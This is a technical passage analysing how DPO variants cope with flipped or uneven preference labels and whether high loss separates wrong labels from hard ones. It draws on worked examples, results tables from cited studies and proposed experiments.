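Suppose half of a dataset is factual questions with 5% of the labels flipped, and the other half is long proofs with 35% flipped. The average is 20%, so a developer who sets ε = 0.2 has the right noise rate for the dataset as a whole.

The rDPO loss averages out to the clean loss when labels flip at the rate ε. If they flip at some other rate η, the same calculation weights the loss for an intact label by 1 − η and the loss for a reversed one by η. The result is

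[(1 − ε − η) ℓ(s) + (η − ε) ℓ(−s)] / (1 − 2ε),

where s is the margin the pair has when its label is intact. For the two groups this comes to:

- Factual questions: 1.25 ℓ(s) − 0.25 ℓ(−s), which equals ℓ(s) − 0.25s.
- Long proofs: 0.75 ℓ(s) + 0.25 ℓ(−s), which equals ℓ(s) + 0.25s.

The loss on the factual questions keeps falling as the margin grows, at a rate of at least 0.25, so training pushes those margins up without limit. The loss on the proofs is the same as plain DPO's loss at a noise rate of 25%. The correction therefore removes only some of the noise from the proofs, while correcting far too much on the factual questions.

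The two losses average to exactly ℓ(s), so a model forced to give both groups the same margin would learn as if from clean labels. But a language model can easily distinguish factual questions from proofs and give them different margins. When the margin is 3 in both groups, rDPO pushes it up on factual questions with a net coefficient of 0.30 and down on proofs with a net coefficient of 0.20.

Conservative DPO errs in the opposite direction because its smoothing acts like extra noise. This raises the effective noise rate in each group to ε + η − 2εη, which is 23% for the factual questions and 41% for the proofs. Every margin stays finite, but the margins are too small in both groups, especially for the proofs.

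The next table shows the preference each rule would converge to if 90% of people truly preferred the better response in both groups. It assumes unlimited labels and a model that can treat the groups separately.

| Rule | Factual questions, 5% flipped | Long proofs, 35% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86% | 62% |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | 72% | 57% |
| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | no finite margin | 70% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 97% | 73% |
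| rDPO, own ε for each group | 90% | 90% |

rDPO does better than plain DPO on the proofs but worse on the factual questions, so a wrong constant harms the cleaner half of the data. Setting ε to the cleanest group's error rate, 0.05, would prevent this. The factual questions then come out at the correct 90%, but the proofs reach only 63%, barely more than under DPO. A separate constant for each group fixes both problems, provided the developer knows the groups and their error rates.

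These figures treat each group as a large number of labels that share one margin. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyse the opposite extreme, where no response appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for each response. They prove that DPO then drives every margin to infinity for any β, including the margins of flipped pairs. Correct and flipped labels therefore don't average out, and the group rates no longer affect the margins. Real training falls between these extremes.

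### When most labels of one kind are wrong

So far, most labels in both groups have been right. Now suppose that a quarter of the pairs are long proofs with 60% of their labels flipped, while the other pairs still have 5% flipped. The dataset's overall noise rate is about 19%, much the same as before. But if 90% of people prefer the correct proof, only 42% of the recorded labels for long proofs will mark it as preferred.

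From those labels, DPO would learn a 42% preference for the correct proof, cDPO 45% and rDPO 37%, with ε = 0.2 for the last two. Dr. DPO at β′ = 1, which follows the majority, would learn 0%. All four methods would favor the incorrect proof, though to different degrees. A global constant below one half can strengthen or weaken the preference in the labels but can't reverse it. rDPO makes the error worse here because its correction moves the 42% share further from 50%.

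### Random flips against length-dependent flips

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), who are not the team behind PLC-DPO, compared the two kinds of noise directly in *Learning Where It Matters*. They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's HH data with up to 40% of the labels flipped, either at random or according to response length, and measured accuracy on held-out pairs, as Wu and colleagues had done. Their method, GAPO, weights each pair by how well its margin holds up under a small unfavourable change to the model's parameters.

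| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, random flips | GAPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr. DPO, flips by length | GAPO, flips by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

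When labels are flipped at random, Dr. DPO beats DPO at every noise level. When the flips depend on length, Dr. DPO is ten points ahead at 10% noise, but five points behind at 20% and seven behind at 40%. At 20% noise and above, it ranks fewer than half of the test pairs correctly.

Cho, Kim and Kim describe the length-dependent flips as selective, creating a "shorter is better" bias. To do this, the flips have to fall on pairs in which the longer response was labelled better. Suppose, for illustration, that those pairs make up half of the dataset. Flipping 20% of the dataset then makes 40% of the labels in that half wrong, and flipping 40% makes 80% of them wrong. If the flips start with the largest differences in length, the pairs in that half with the largest differences are all mislabelled well before 40% of the dataset is flipped. Across the whole dataset, the shorter response would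 be labelled better in 70% of pairs after 20% are flipped, and in 90% after 40% are flipped.

This would explain why Dr. DPO collapses, since it discounts labels that contradict the dominant pattern. At 10% the labels still mostly favor quality, so Dr. DPO discounts the exceptions. At 20% length may have become the dominant pattern, in which case the labels it discounts are the correct ones. A model that always preferred the shorter response would score 45% if the longer one was better in 55% of the test pairs, so the final figure of 44.9% is about what a pure length rule might score. This explanation is an inference from the accuracies. Breaking them down by which response was longer would test it.

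In the table, DPO scores lower with 10% length-dependent flips than with 40%, which no explanation based on majorities predicts, and each cell is a single figure with no error bar. The Dr. DPO results at 0% and at 40% random flips match Wu and colleagues' published results to the decimal, so they may come from that paper rather than a new run. That would make the comparison between random and length-dependent flips less exact, though hardly enough to erase the 14-point gap at 40%. GAPO also divides each response's log-probability by its length, which could protect it from a length bias regardless of its weights, but it still does no better than DPO with 40% length-dependent flips.

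Length can mislead a model even when every label is right. Fisch and colleagues trained a reward model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, used it to relabel all the pairs, and treated the new labels as correct. The longer summary won in 61% of pairs. They then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time. Every label in these sets was correct by that standard, since only the mix of pairs had changed. Training was harder when shorter summaries won more often, and the best value of β varied with the mix.

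Their remedy trains the language model to match a reward model's scores instead of the raw labels. The most robust version used five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias. When the training data favoured short summaries, the reward model that best matched the language model often had the opposite bias. This version beat DPO significantly whenever shorter summaries were preferred at least half the time. But the researchers knew that length was the misleading feature and built the five subsets around it. A developer facing an unknown bias would not know which subsets to draw.

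### FA-DPO: a flip rate for each pair

If errors depend on the pair, the correction could depend on it too. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, propose flipping-aware DPO, or FA-DPO. It assumes that a Bradley-Terry annotator first produces a label, and that some outside cause such as distraction then reverses it with a probability εₓ that varies from pair to pair. The loss is the negative log-probability of the label that results:

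−log [(1 − εₓ) σ(s) + εₓ σ(−s)].

With a constant ε, this is the more literal loss that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues considered and set aside. Its update coefficient, writing p for σ(s), is

[(1 − 2εₓ) p / ((1 − 2εₓ) p + εₓ)] × (1 − p).

At εₓ = 0 the method is plain DPO. At 0.5 the coefficient is zero, so the pair has no effect. Above 0.5 it is negative, and training moves the model towards the response labelled as rejected. For a pair with a margin of −2, the coefficient is 0.88 at εₓ = 0, 0.23 at 0.2 and −0.09 at 0.8. If the pair is hard but correctly labelled, 0.88 is ideal. If its label is flipped, the ideal is −0.12, which is close to −0.09. The method could therefore treat both kinds of pair almost perfectly if there were a way to tell them apart.

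A logistic regression estimates εₓ from three kinds of features. For each kind, it uses the average over the two responses and the absolute difference between them.

- Length, because long responses may tire annotators.
- Log-probability under the language model, as a sign of text that is hard to read.
- Implicit reward, where a small difference suggests a close comparison.

Swapping the two responses leaves all six numbers unchanged. Xu, Ye and colleagues chose this deliberately because the order of the responses in a pair is arbitrary, but it limits the errors that the method can describe. The method can learn that annotators often err when the responses differ greatly in length, but not that they err mainly when the longer response is worse, as annotators who favor long answers would. For example, if the proofs in the hard correct pair and the flipped pair have matching lengths, the length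 features are identical and can't distinguish the two pairs.

The labels alone also can't determine both the preference and the flip rate, because replacing p with 1 − p and εₓ with 1 − εₓ does not change the probability inside the loss. For example, labels that favour A 82% of the time fit a 90% preference for A with 10% of labels flipped and a 90% preference for B with 90% flipped equally well. To choose between such explanations, FA-DPO restricts the flip model to a small set of features, so that it can't explain each pair arbitrarily, and uses a warm-up to give the language model an initial estimate of the preferences.

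The pseudocode in the extended version of the paper (2025) sets out the training procedure.

1. Train the language model with the ordinary DPO loss.
2. Hold the language model fixed and update the flip model for a set number of steps.
3. Hold the flip model fixed and update the language model for a set number of steps.
4. Draw a new batch and repeat steps 2 and 3.

Two theorems support the method. One shows that the language model learns the clean preferences if the flip probabilities are correct, and the other shows that the flip model converges quickly if the language model's preferences are already correct. Neither covers the realistic case in which both start out wrong, so the method depends heavily on the warm-up. With 20% of labels flipped on the HH_Golden dataset, accuracy was 77 to 85% without the warm-up and 97 to 99% with it, depending on how many steps each model took per turn.

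### What the FA-DPO experiments show about global rules

For the main experiments, Xu, Ye and colleagues built a logistic flip model on features of this kind and adjusted it until the desired share of pairs scored above 0.8. They then flipped every pair above that threshold and no others, which is an extreme form of structured noise. They gave FA-DPO only the length features, so that its flip model would not match the true one exactly.

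The results are easiest to interpret for Pythia-1B on HH_Golden, where chosen and rejected responses come from visibly different distributions. The figures are accuracies on unflipped test pairs.

| Loss | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 98.9 | 93.5 | 83.5 | 73.3 | 58.6 |
| cDPO | 99.2 | 93.2 | 82.5 | 73.3 | 60.9 |
| rDPO | 96.8 | 96.7 | 87.8 | 73.7 | 56.8 |
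| ROPO | 98.8 | 93.3 | 82.9 | 72.3 | 62.0 |
| FA-DPO | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 98.8 |

A model that learned the right preference outside the flipped region and the wrong one inside it would score about 90, 80, 70 and 60% in the last four columns. DPO, cDPO and ROPO all come within about four points of those scores. This matches the calculation for mostly wrong labels and suggests that these losses did little to stop the model from learning the wrong preference where the labels were wrong.

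Robust DPO (rDPO) does somewhat better than DPO at noise rates of 10, 20 and 30% but worse at 40%. The same happens on UltraFeedback, where rDPO scores 65.9 to DPO's 61.8 at 10% noise but 47.7 to 51.9 at 40%. This is probably because pairs share parameters. While the flipped region is small, the correct pattern from the rest of the data spreads into it, and rDPO helps by keeping weight on pairs the model has already learned. A constant correction can therefore still help when errors are unevenly distributed, at least at moderate noise rates.

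FA-DPO's near-perfect recovery is less surprising because its flip model belongs to the same family as the one that created the noise. Even though the flip model used only length, its predicted flip probabilities had a correlation of 0.935 with the actual ones. FA-DPO kept its advantage in larger models. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, it reached an accuracy of about 79% with both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, while the best of the other methods reached 67% and 64%, respectively. Win rates were less consistent. With Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate rose from 56% at 20% flips to 65% at 30%, although its accuracy fell.

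The runs without added flips are more relevant to real errors. In these runs, FA-DPO used all of its features to look for patterns in the datasets' own mistakes. Its accuracy on UltraFeedback was 73.1%, compared with 70.8% for ROPO and 68.2% for DPO, but its win rate was about the same as DPO's (66.9% and 67.0%). The higher accuracy is only weak evidence that some real errors depend on these features. The loss also reduces the influence of pairs that contradict the model, which can raise accuracy even when errors are evenly spread.

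### Where real errors fall

The most direct way to check whether wrong labels cluster is to collect the same judgement twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten participants compared the same responses again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so for 17 of the 29 pairs they had first called "slightly better" (59%) and for 34 of the other 46 (74%). The researchers then tested their models only on the pairs with a clear winner. With so few comparisons, the difference could be chance, but lower agreement on close pairs is the expected result.

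Even a firm result of this kind would not refute the uniform assumption, because a Bradley-Terry annotator is less consistent on close pairs. Reward differences of about 0.9 and 1.7 would produce the two agreement rates without any flips. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume only that the flips added after the Bradley-Terry stage are uniform, so their model allows unreliable labels to be more common on close pairs. That assumption fails if people make more mistakes on one kind of pair than on another that is equally clear-cut.

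The audit in *First-Order In-Context Shapley* also doesn't show whether wrong labels are spread evenly. It found more wrong labels among automatically flagged pairs than among random ones, which shows that some errors are detectable. But any detector that works at all would give the same kind of result even if labels were flipped uniformly.

Research on other labelling tasks gives more specific reasons to expect wrong labels to cluster. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) studied three annotators who labelled tweets by sentiment. Their disagreements were concentrated between negative and neutral (1,448 cases), and this concentration grew in later batches. The annotators also gave longer and longer runs of the same label. If preference annotators behave the same way, their errors would depend on when they labelled a pair as well as on what it contained.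 However, sentiment labels differ from comparisons, and disagreement over a fuzzy boundary isn't necessarily an error.

One finding from the same study fits the uniform assumption better. Haste is an obvious possible cause of clustered mistakes, but annotators spent almost the same time on tweets they disagreed on as on tweets they agreed on, even though they sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9.

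Annotators' reliability seems to vary by degrees. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, relative to a random baseline for that person. Most people were more consistent than chance, and the scores spread out smoothly, with no separate cluster of bad annotators. This is evidence against a single noise rate for the whole dataset, and against the idea that removing a few careless people would leave clean data. These differences do the least harm to a global rule when many annotators label each kind of pair, because their error rates then average out within each kind. If one unreliable person labels all the medical questions, the noise rate for medicine is that person's noise rate.

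How annotators read a pair may also help identify doubtful labels. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded reading behaviour during preference labelling. Annotators returned to a section they had already left in 54% of trials, more often to the response they chose than to the one they rejected. Rereading was associated with agreement between annotators, while longer and looping reading paths were associated with disagreement. Disagreement was therefore not random across trials, but the correlation does not show whether a looping path means the annotator made a mistake or the two responses were hard to tell apart.

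These findings make perfectly even noise unlikely, but they do not show how uneven it is. Nor do they show that any recognisable kind of preference pair has mostly wrong labels, the condition under which a global rule becomes harmful rather than just imprecise. The length-dependent flips and the threshold flips create that condition by design.

### What would settle the matter

Researchers could test this using pairs with a nearly unanimous right answer, such as a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. The Bradley-Terry model predicts almost no honest disagreement on these pairs, so the share of wrong labels is close to the flip rate. Researchers could take a random sample of such pairs from a real training set, check the original labels against the known answers, and compare the rates across lengths, topics, annotators and stages of labelling. About 250 pairs of each kind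 would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between flip rates of 15% and 25%. Larger differences, such as the 5% and 35% in the two-group example, would need far fewer pairs.

The direction of the errors matters as much as their frequency. Researchers would have to count mistakes separately for pairs where the longer response is correct and pairs where it is not, because neither FA-DPO's features nor rDPO's single constant captures a difference in error rates between the two groups. Pairs without a checkable answer need a different design, for example a panel that judges each pair several times, with the responses in both orders and with padding added to one. A panel that only votes on the original pairs could share the original annotators' bias toward long answers.

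A developer could then use the measured rates in training to compare rDPO with a single constant, rDPO with a constant for each group, and a plain DPO baseline, all on the real labels and with several random seeds. If separate constants gave clearly better results on the checked pairs, the unevenness would be large enough to matter. If the two versions of rDPO tied, the developer could keep the single constant even though the noise is not perfectly even.

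## Can a high loss tell a wrong label from a hard one?

A developer can check a few hundred labels against known answers, but rarely a whole dataset. For the remaining pairs, the loss is the easiest clue to get, because training already computes it. Dr. DPO, ROPO, CompassDPO and PLC-DPO all treat a high loss as a sign that a label may be wrong. Liang and colleagues note that researchers use the same clue when training image classifiers on noisy labels, but Liang's team found it much weaker for preference pairs.

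### Why flipped pairs stand out

Correct labels push the model in a common direction, which random flips don't. In the earlier example of 100 similar pairs with 20 flipped, every pair has a coefficient of 0.5 at the first DPO step, so 80 pairs push the model towards the better response and 20 push it away. The net push is 0.3 per pair towards the better response. Because the same parameters determine every pair's margin, that step raises the margins of the correct pairs and lowers those of the flipped ones.

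When the model favours the better response by a margin m, a correct label has loss ℓ(m) and a flipped one has loss ℓ(−m), which is larger by exactly m. The gap between the two losses therefore grows only as fast as the model learns the underlying preference.

Under plain DPO, the losses on correct and wrong labels never separate very far. If 90% of people prefer the better response and 20% of labels are flipped, a flexible model with unlimited data settles at an implicit reward margin of 1.05 between the two responses. With 40% flipped, the margin is only 0.32, so a high loss becomes weaker evidence of a wrong label as the noise increases.

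Liang and colleagues turn this into a theorem about half-trained models. Let P₁ be the share of people who prefer the better response in a correctly labelled pair, and P₂ the same share for a flipped pair. The correct pair is certain to have the lower loss only if the model's probabilities are within

(1 − 2ε)/2 × (P₁ + P₂ − 1)

of the values that DPO would eventually reach. With ε = 0.3 and both shares at 60%, that is 4 percentage points. For the second term of the ROPO loss on its own, the allowed distance is 50 points, which seems far easier to meet.

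However, the two distances are measured to different end points. In this example, DPO moves the model toward a probability of 54%, while ROPO's second term moves it toward 100%. An untrained model gives 50%, which is 4 points from the first and 50 from the second, so both conditions only require the model to have moved in the right direction. DPO's real weakness is its small margin for error. A model that never gets beyond 54% will rank the pair wrongly if the influence of other pairs lowers its probability by more than 4 points.

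### The model has to beat the labels

How good a clue the loss is depends on how often the model ranks responses correctly. Call a loss high when it exceeds 0.69, which means that the model disagrees with the label. This happens in two cases: the label is wrong and the model is right, or the label is right and the model is wrong. If the model ranks a share a of pairs correctly, whether or not their labels are flipped, the share of flipped labels among the high-loss pairs is

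εa / [εa + (1 − ε)(1 − a)].

| Pairs the model ranks correctly | High-loss pairs with flipped labels, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 65% | 32% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 95% | 83% |

The share exceeds one half only when a > 1 − ε, meaning the model is more accurate than the labels it learns from. A model can achieve this by averaging out random errors, but that is hard with real preference data.

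On HH-RLHF, Pythia-2.8B trained with DPO agreed with about 63% of held-out labels. If 18% of those labels were wrong, as Gemini 3.1 Pro judged, the model's real accuracy would be about 71%, and only a little over a third of its high-loss pairs would be mislabelled. Larger models should do better. The formula also assumes that the model errs equally often on flipped and correct pairs. This assumption fails if the model has learned the annotators' biases.

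### Before the margins carry information

Every pair starts with a margin of 0, so all pairs have the same loss at first. CompassDPO and PLC-DPO therefore use plain DPO during this early period.

In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) train the model twice instead. They first use DPO or SimPO, a similar method that has no reference model. They then return to the original model and train it with DPO, using the finished model from the first run as the reference. If the first run used DPO with the same β and left a pair with a margin of s, that pair starts the second run with a coefficient of σ(s). The order of the coefficients is the reverse of plain DPO's, with the easy correct pair starting at 0.95, the near tie at 0.50, and the hard and flipped pairs at 0.12 each.

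Pan and colleagues report average gains of 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and 2.6 points on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark. The AlpacaEval figure is a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The gains are consistent with the idea that high-loss pairs should get less weight, but they do not show that those pairs were mislabelled.

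### After the model has memorised the flips

A wrong label's high loss can also disappear late in training. If a flipped pair has few similar pairs in the dataset to hold its margin down, its large DPO coefficient makes the model fit it quickly. Once its margin reaches 3, its loss is 0.05, the same as the easy correct pair's. Dr. DPO would then weight the two equally, and Pre-DPO would carry the mistake into its second run with a coefficient of 0.95.

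Liang and colleagues measured this most directly, comparing the losses of flipped and unflipped training pairs in Llama-2-7B on TL;DR. Under DPO, the two distributions looked similar after one pass over the data and more similar after two. But for the second pass they measured losses against the model from the end of the first, which resets every margin to 0. The gap between the distributions may therefore have narrowed partly because the reference changed, and not only because of memorisation.

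Under DPO, 34% of the pairs in the paper's highest-loss fifth had flipped labels. The paper's experiments flipped either 20% or 40% of all labels. If the 34% figure comes from the 20% setting, ranking by loss did 14 percentage points better than drawing pairs at random, but if it comes from the 40% setting, ranking by loss did worse than a random draw.

Win rates also point towards memorisation. When Llama-2-7B was trained with DPO on TL;DR without added flips, extra training raised its win rate from 49.0% after the first pass to 53.6% after the second. With 20% of labels flipped, extra training lowered the win rate from 42.4% after the first pass to 39.2% after the third.

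In the PLC-DPO paper, the margin-based flip weight ranked a flipped pair above an unaltered one 73% of the time. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width and 20% of all pairs were flipped, about 42% of the pairs in the most suspect fifth of the data would be flipped. That is about twice the base rate, but most pairs in that fifth would still be correctly labeled.

A developer can avoid memorisation by scoring each pair with a model that has never trained on it. This requires extra training runs, and it doesn't help distinguish a mislabelled pair from one that is hard because few others resemble it.

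### Correct labels that stay hard

Suppose 50 of the 10,000 pairs in a dataset teach the model not to guess a child's dose of medicine. The chosen response asks for the child's weight and refers the parent to a pharmacist, and the rejected one confidently gives a dose. In most other pairs the chosen response is the more complete one, so the model favours the response that gives a dose, and all 50 pairs have margins of −2.

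Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 gives each of these pairs an eighth of the weight it gives an easy pair with a margin of 3. A filter that drops the 2,000 pairs with the highest losses might remove all 50. The developer probably wouldn't notice, because getting every pair of this kind wrong in similar held-out data lowers accuracy by half a percentage point.

The closest measurement comes from *No Preference Left Behind* (2024), which tracked margins on conflicting preferences during DPO training of GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B. Margins rose for pairs that reflected the majority preference but stayed negative and fell further for pairs that reflected minority preferences. A rare safety lesson should be easier to learn than those minority preferences, since no other pair directly contradicts it. Until the model learns it, though, its loss will look the same as that of a wrong label.

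Liang and colleagues acknowledge a related danger in their own filter. It could remove a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination from the training data because the prompt's label was wrong. Their replacement pairs keep the subject in the data, but if the dropped label was right, the data still lose a correct comparison.

Other researchers treat the same number as a measure of difficulty. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects training pairs by the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards, which is the DPO margin.

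### GAPO: testing how fragile a margin is

In GAPO, Cho, Kim and Kim use as evidence both the size of the margin and how well it survives a small change to the model. For each batch, training goes as follows.

1. Compute each pair's margin M. GAPO uses the average log-probability per token of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, with no reference model.
2. Average the margins over the batch and find the direction in which a change to the model's parameters would lower that average fastest.
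3. Shift the parameters a small distance ρ in that direction. The main experiments use ρ = 0.05.
4. Recompute every margin and record how far it fell. Call this fall Γ. Then restore the original parameters.
5. Take a training step in which each pair's gradient has the weight β σ(γ − βΓ), where β and γ are constants.

With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, a pair whose margin does not change has a weight of 1.24. The weight is 0.76 if the margin falls by 0.5, and 0.36 if it falls by 1. The formula does not include the current margin, so a hard pair and a flipped pair with equal margins can receive different weights. The extra computation makes each step take roughly twice as long as in SimPO.

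It is less obvious why a wrong label should make a margin fall further. For small shifts, Cho, Kim and Kim show that

Γ ≈ ρ × (size of the pair's gradient) × (alignment with the batch),

where the gradient is that of the pair's margin and alignment is the cosine of the angle between it and the batch's average gradient. Now consider a flipped pair that contradicts a lesson shared by the rest of its batch. Its gradient points the opposite way, so the shift raises its margin, Γ is negative and the pair gets extra weight. On this account, GAPO would favour the very labels that it should discount.

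That seems to happen rarely. In a trained Mistral-7B model, 99.4% of 1,984 pairs had positive alignment, with a median of 0.084. But each batch held 64 pairs, and a pair's own gradient is part of the batch average. If 64 gradients of equal size were orthogonal, each would still have an alignment of 1/√64, or 0.125, with their average. The fall in the margin may therefore mainly reflect the size of the pair's own gradient. Consistent with this, ranking pairs by the approximate Γ and by gradient size alone gave a rank correlation of 0.91.

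Weighting by gradient size alone helped less than GAPO did, so gradient size does not fully explain GAPO's gain. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B reached a length-controlled win rate of 32.1% with SimPO, 33.5% with weights based on gradient size and 35.7% with GAPO.

To see how GAPO weighted wrong labels, the researchers flipped 20% of labels at random and followed 2,000 pairs through one pass of training. At the end of the pass, 30.1% of pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth had flipped labels, compared with 16.9% in the highest-weighted fifth. If exactly 20% of the sample was flipped, the rate in the middle three-fifths was about 18%. GAPO's weights thus separated a bottom group with more wrong labels but hardly distinguished among the other pairs.

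About 280 of the 400 pairs with the lowest weights, or 70%, had unflipped labels. Cho, Kim and Kim say that the weight is not a noise classifier and that most pairs even in this group are clean. Flipped pairs had an average weight 16.9% lower than clean ones, which reduced their share of the total weight from 20% to about 17%. Some of the 280 may have been mislabelled before the experiment began, but a developer who discarded the lowest-weighted fifth would still lose more than two unflipped pairs for every flipped one.

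### Are the distrusted pairs worth keeping?

Discarding correct pairs does little harm if the model couldn't have learned much from them. Cho, Kim and Kim tested the value of fragile pairs by measuring Γ before preference training. They then trained separate SimPO models on the 30% of pairs with the smallest falls, the 30% with the largest, and a random 30%. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and the last column gives the share of 2,000 held-out pairs that each model ranked as labelled.

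| Training pairs | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | GSM8K (%) | Held-out pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest falls | 13.8 | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Random | 12.8 | 54.3 | 61.0 |
| Largest falls | 9.8 | 54.8 | 61.8 |

The model trained on the most fragile pairs wrote worse responses than the one trained on random pairs, but it was slightly better at mathematics and at ranking held-out responses. It also drifted furthest from its starting point. Fragile pairs evidently contain a usable signal, although learning from them seems to make the model worse in other ways.

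In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for dropping hard pairs. They argue that a correctly labelled pair can still be harmful if it requires a distinction beyond the model's capacity. (This is a different team from the one that measured the effect of noise rates.)

They first checked that difficulty is a stable property of a pair. For 300 test pairs, they recorded the training step after which the model's margin stayed above 0.4. Across 40 runs, covering four models and ten training subsets for each, the pairs became learnable in much the same order. They then tested a measure that takes less compute. They split the dataset in half, trained a model with DPO on each half and computed its loss on the other half. They did this three times and averaged the three losses for each pair. This gave nearly the same ranking, with correlations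 of 0.92 to 0.93. Because no model scores a pair it has trained on, memorisation can't lower the loss on a flipped label.

The main experiment used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two datasets, UltraFeedback and a smaller, cleaner set of about 7,000 pairs. The researchers trained on all pairs in random order, on all pairs from easy to hard, and on only the easiest 50 or 60%. Performance dropped when training reached the hard pairs, with win rate on UltraFeedback falling by an average of 9.4%. Training on easy pairs alone did better than ordinary DPO, and shuffling them made little difference, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs and not from the order. The learning rate doesn't explain the benefit, because the researchers tuned it for ordinary DPO and used the same value throughout.

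The paper's method, Selective DPO, drops the harder half of UltraFeedback and trains on the rest from easy to hard. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates. Label flipping means reversing labels that a separate reward model classifies as wrong, and label smoothing is cDPO with ε = 0.4.

| Method | Mistral-7B, length-controlled (%) | Mistral-7B, raw (%) | Llama-3-8B, length-controlled (%) | Llama-3-8B, raw (%) |
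|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 18.2 | 15.5 |
| Label flipping | 15.4 | 13.1 | 19.1 | 15.9 |
| Label smoothing | 15.2 | 12.7 | 17.7 | 14.8 |
| Selective DPO | 27.1 | 28.9 | 24.9 | 25.3 |

The raw win rate rises by 10 to 16 points, or 7 to 12 after correcting for length. Gao, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to produce longer answers. Even the smaller gains are large for a method that only removes data. Losing hard pairs therefore looks useful for general helpfulness, and it is certainly not disastrous.

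On GSM8K, however, all four models scored lower with Selective DPO than with DPO. Mistral-7B scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. The gap between the two methods was 6.1 points for Llama-3-8B, 2.4 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.8 for Gemma-2-9B. The researchers give two reasons: many of the hard pairs they had removed were mathematical, and Mistral often gave the right answer in the wrong format. Keeping the easiest 60% of pairs instead of 50% raised Mistral's score to 28.6%, so restoring a tenth of the dataset reversed most of the loss relative to DPO.

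Rare safety lessons could be lost in the same way. Like mathematics, they may be concentrated among the high-loss pairs and contribute almost nothing to an average win rate. The study has no safety benchmark, so the comparison with mathematics is an inference, but a higher AlpacaEval score is not evidence that the model learned these lessons.

Pairs can also be unhelpful without being harmful. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) found that pairs with small differences in reward-model score trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct poorly, giving a length-controlled win rate of 34.6%, but that no type of pair left the model worse than it was before preference training. The small-difference pairs were closer to near ties than to hard pairs, and a lower weight is easier to justify for near ties.

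### Too hard, or just wrong?

Gao, Li and colleagues argue that wrong labels are not the main reason why hard pairs hurt training. They reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, retrained Mistral-7B, and saw no improvement. But reversing a whole group helps only if most of its labels are wrong, so this test can't rule out a large amount of noise. If a fifth of all labels were wrong and all of them were in the hardest 40%, half of that group's labels would be wrong both before and after the reversal.

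The label-flipping row in the table is better evidence because the researchers reversed only suspect labels. Reversing them raised the length-controlled win rate by less than a point. If the reward model had caught most of the wrong labels, this would show that they explain little of the harm, but it may have missed many.

The examples printed in the paper suggest that high-loss pairs include both wrong labels and hard tasks. Around the 60th percentile of loss, the labels were right and the tasks needed long addition or translation from Japanese to Filipino. At the highest losses, two of the three pairs were clearly mislabelled. In one, the prompt asked for punctuation, and the chosen response added an unrequested essay about the coast while the rejected response did only what was asked. Six examples are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the most extreme losses often coming from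 wrong labels and less extreme high losses often coming from hard tasks.

The best share of the data to keep rose with model size, from about 64% for the Qwen-2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion. Either hard pairs or wrong labels could explain this trend. The wrong labels are the same for every model, so larger models may be learning from pairs that were too hard for smaller ones. But a more accurate model also ranks wrong labels closer to the top by loss, so a developer can remove them by cutting a smaller share of the data.

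To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to correct the labels of hard pairs without removing the pairs. They could start with tasks that have checkable answers, add safety prompts judged by specialists, rank all the pairs by held-out loss and re-examine the hardest 40%. They would then train five versions of the same model, with several random seeds each:

- on every pair with its original label;
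- without the hardest 40%;
- without a random 40%, to control for the amount of data;
- on every pair, with the errors among the hardest 40% corrected;
- on every pair except those whose labels turned out to be wrong.

If wrong labels cause the damage, correcting them should bring most of the benefit of dropping all the high-loss pairs. If the pairs are too difficult for the model, performance should stay low even with perfect labels, and the damage should shrink in a larger model.

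The researchers should score the safety prompts separately from general helpfulness. About 200 test prompts per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop in safe answers from 90% to 80%. Adding Dr. DPO to the comparison would show whether its softer weighting preserves what the model learns from rare pairs that a filter removes. If Dr. DPO raised the average score but lowered the safety score, the developer would have to protect those pairs using something other than the loss.

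## Is disagreement between annotators noise?

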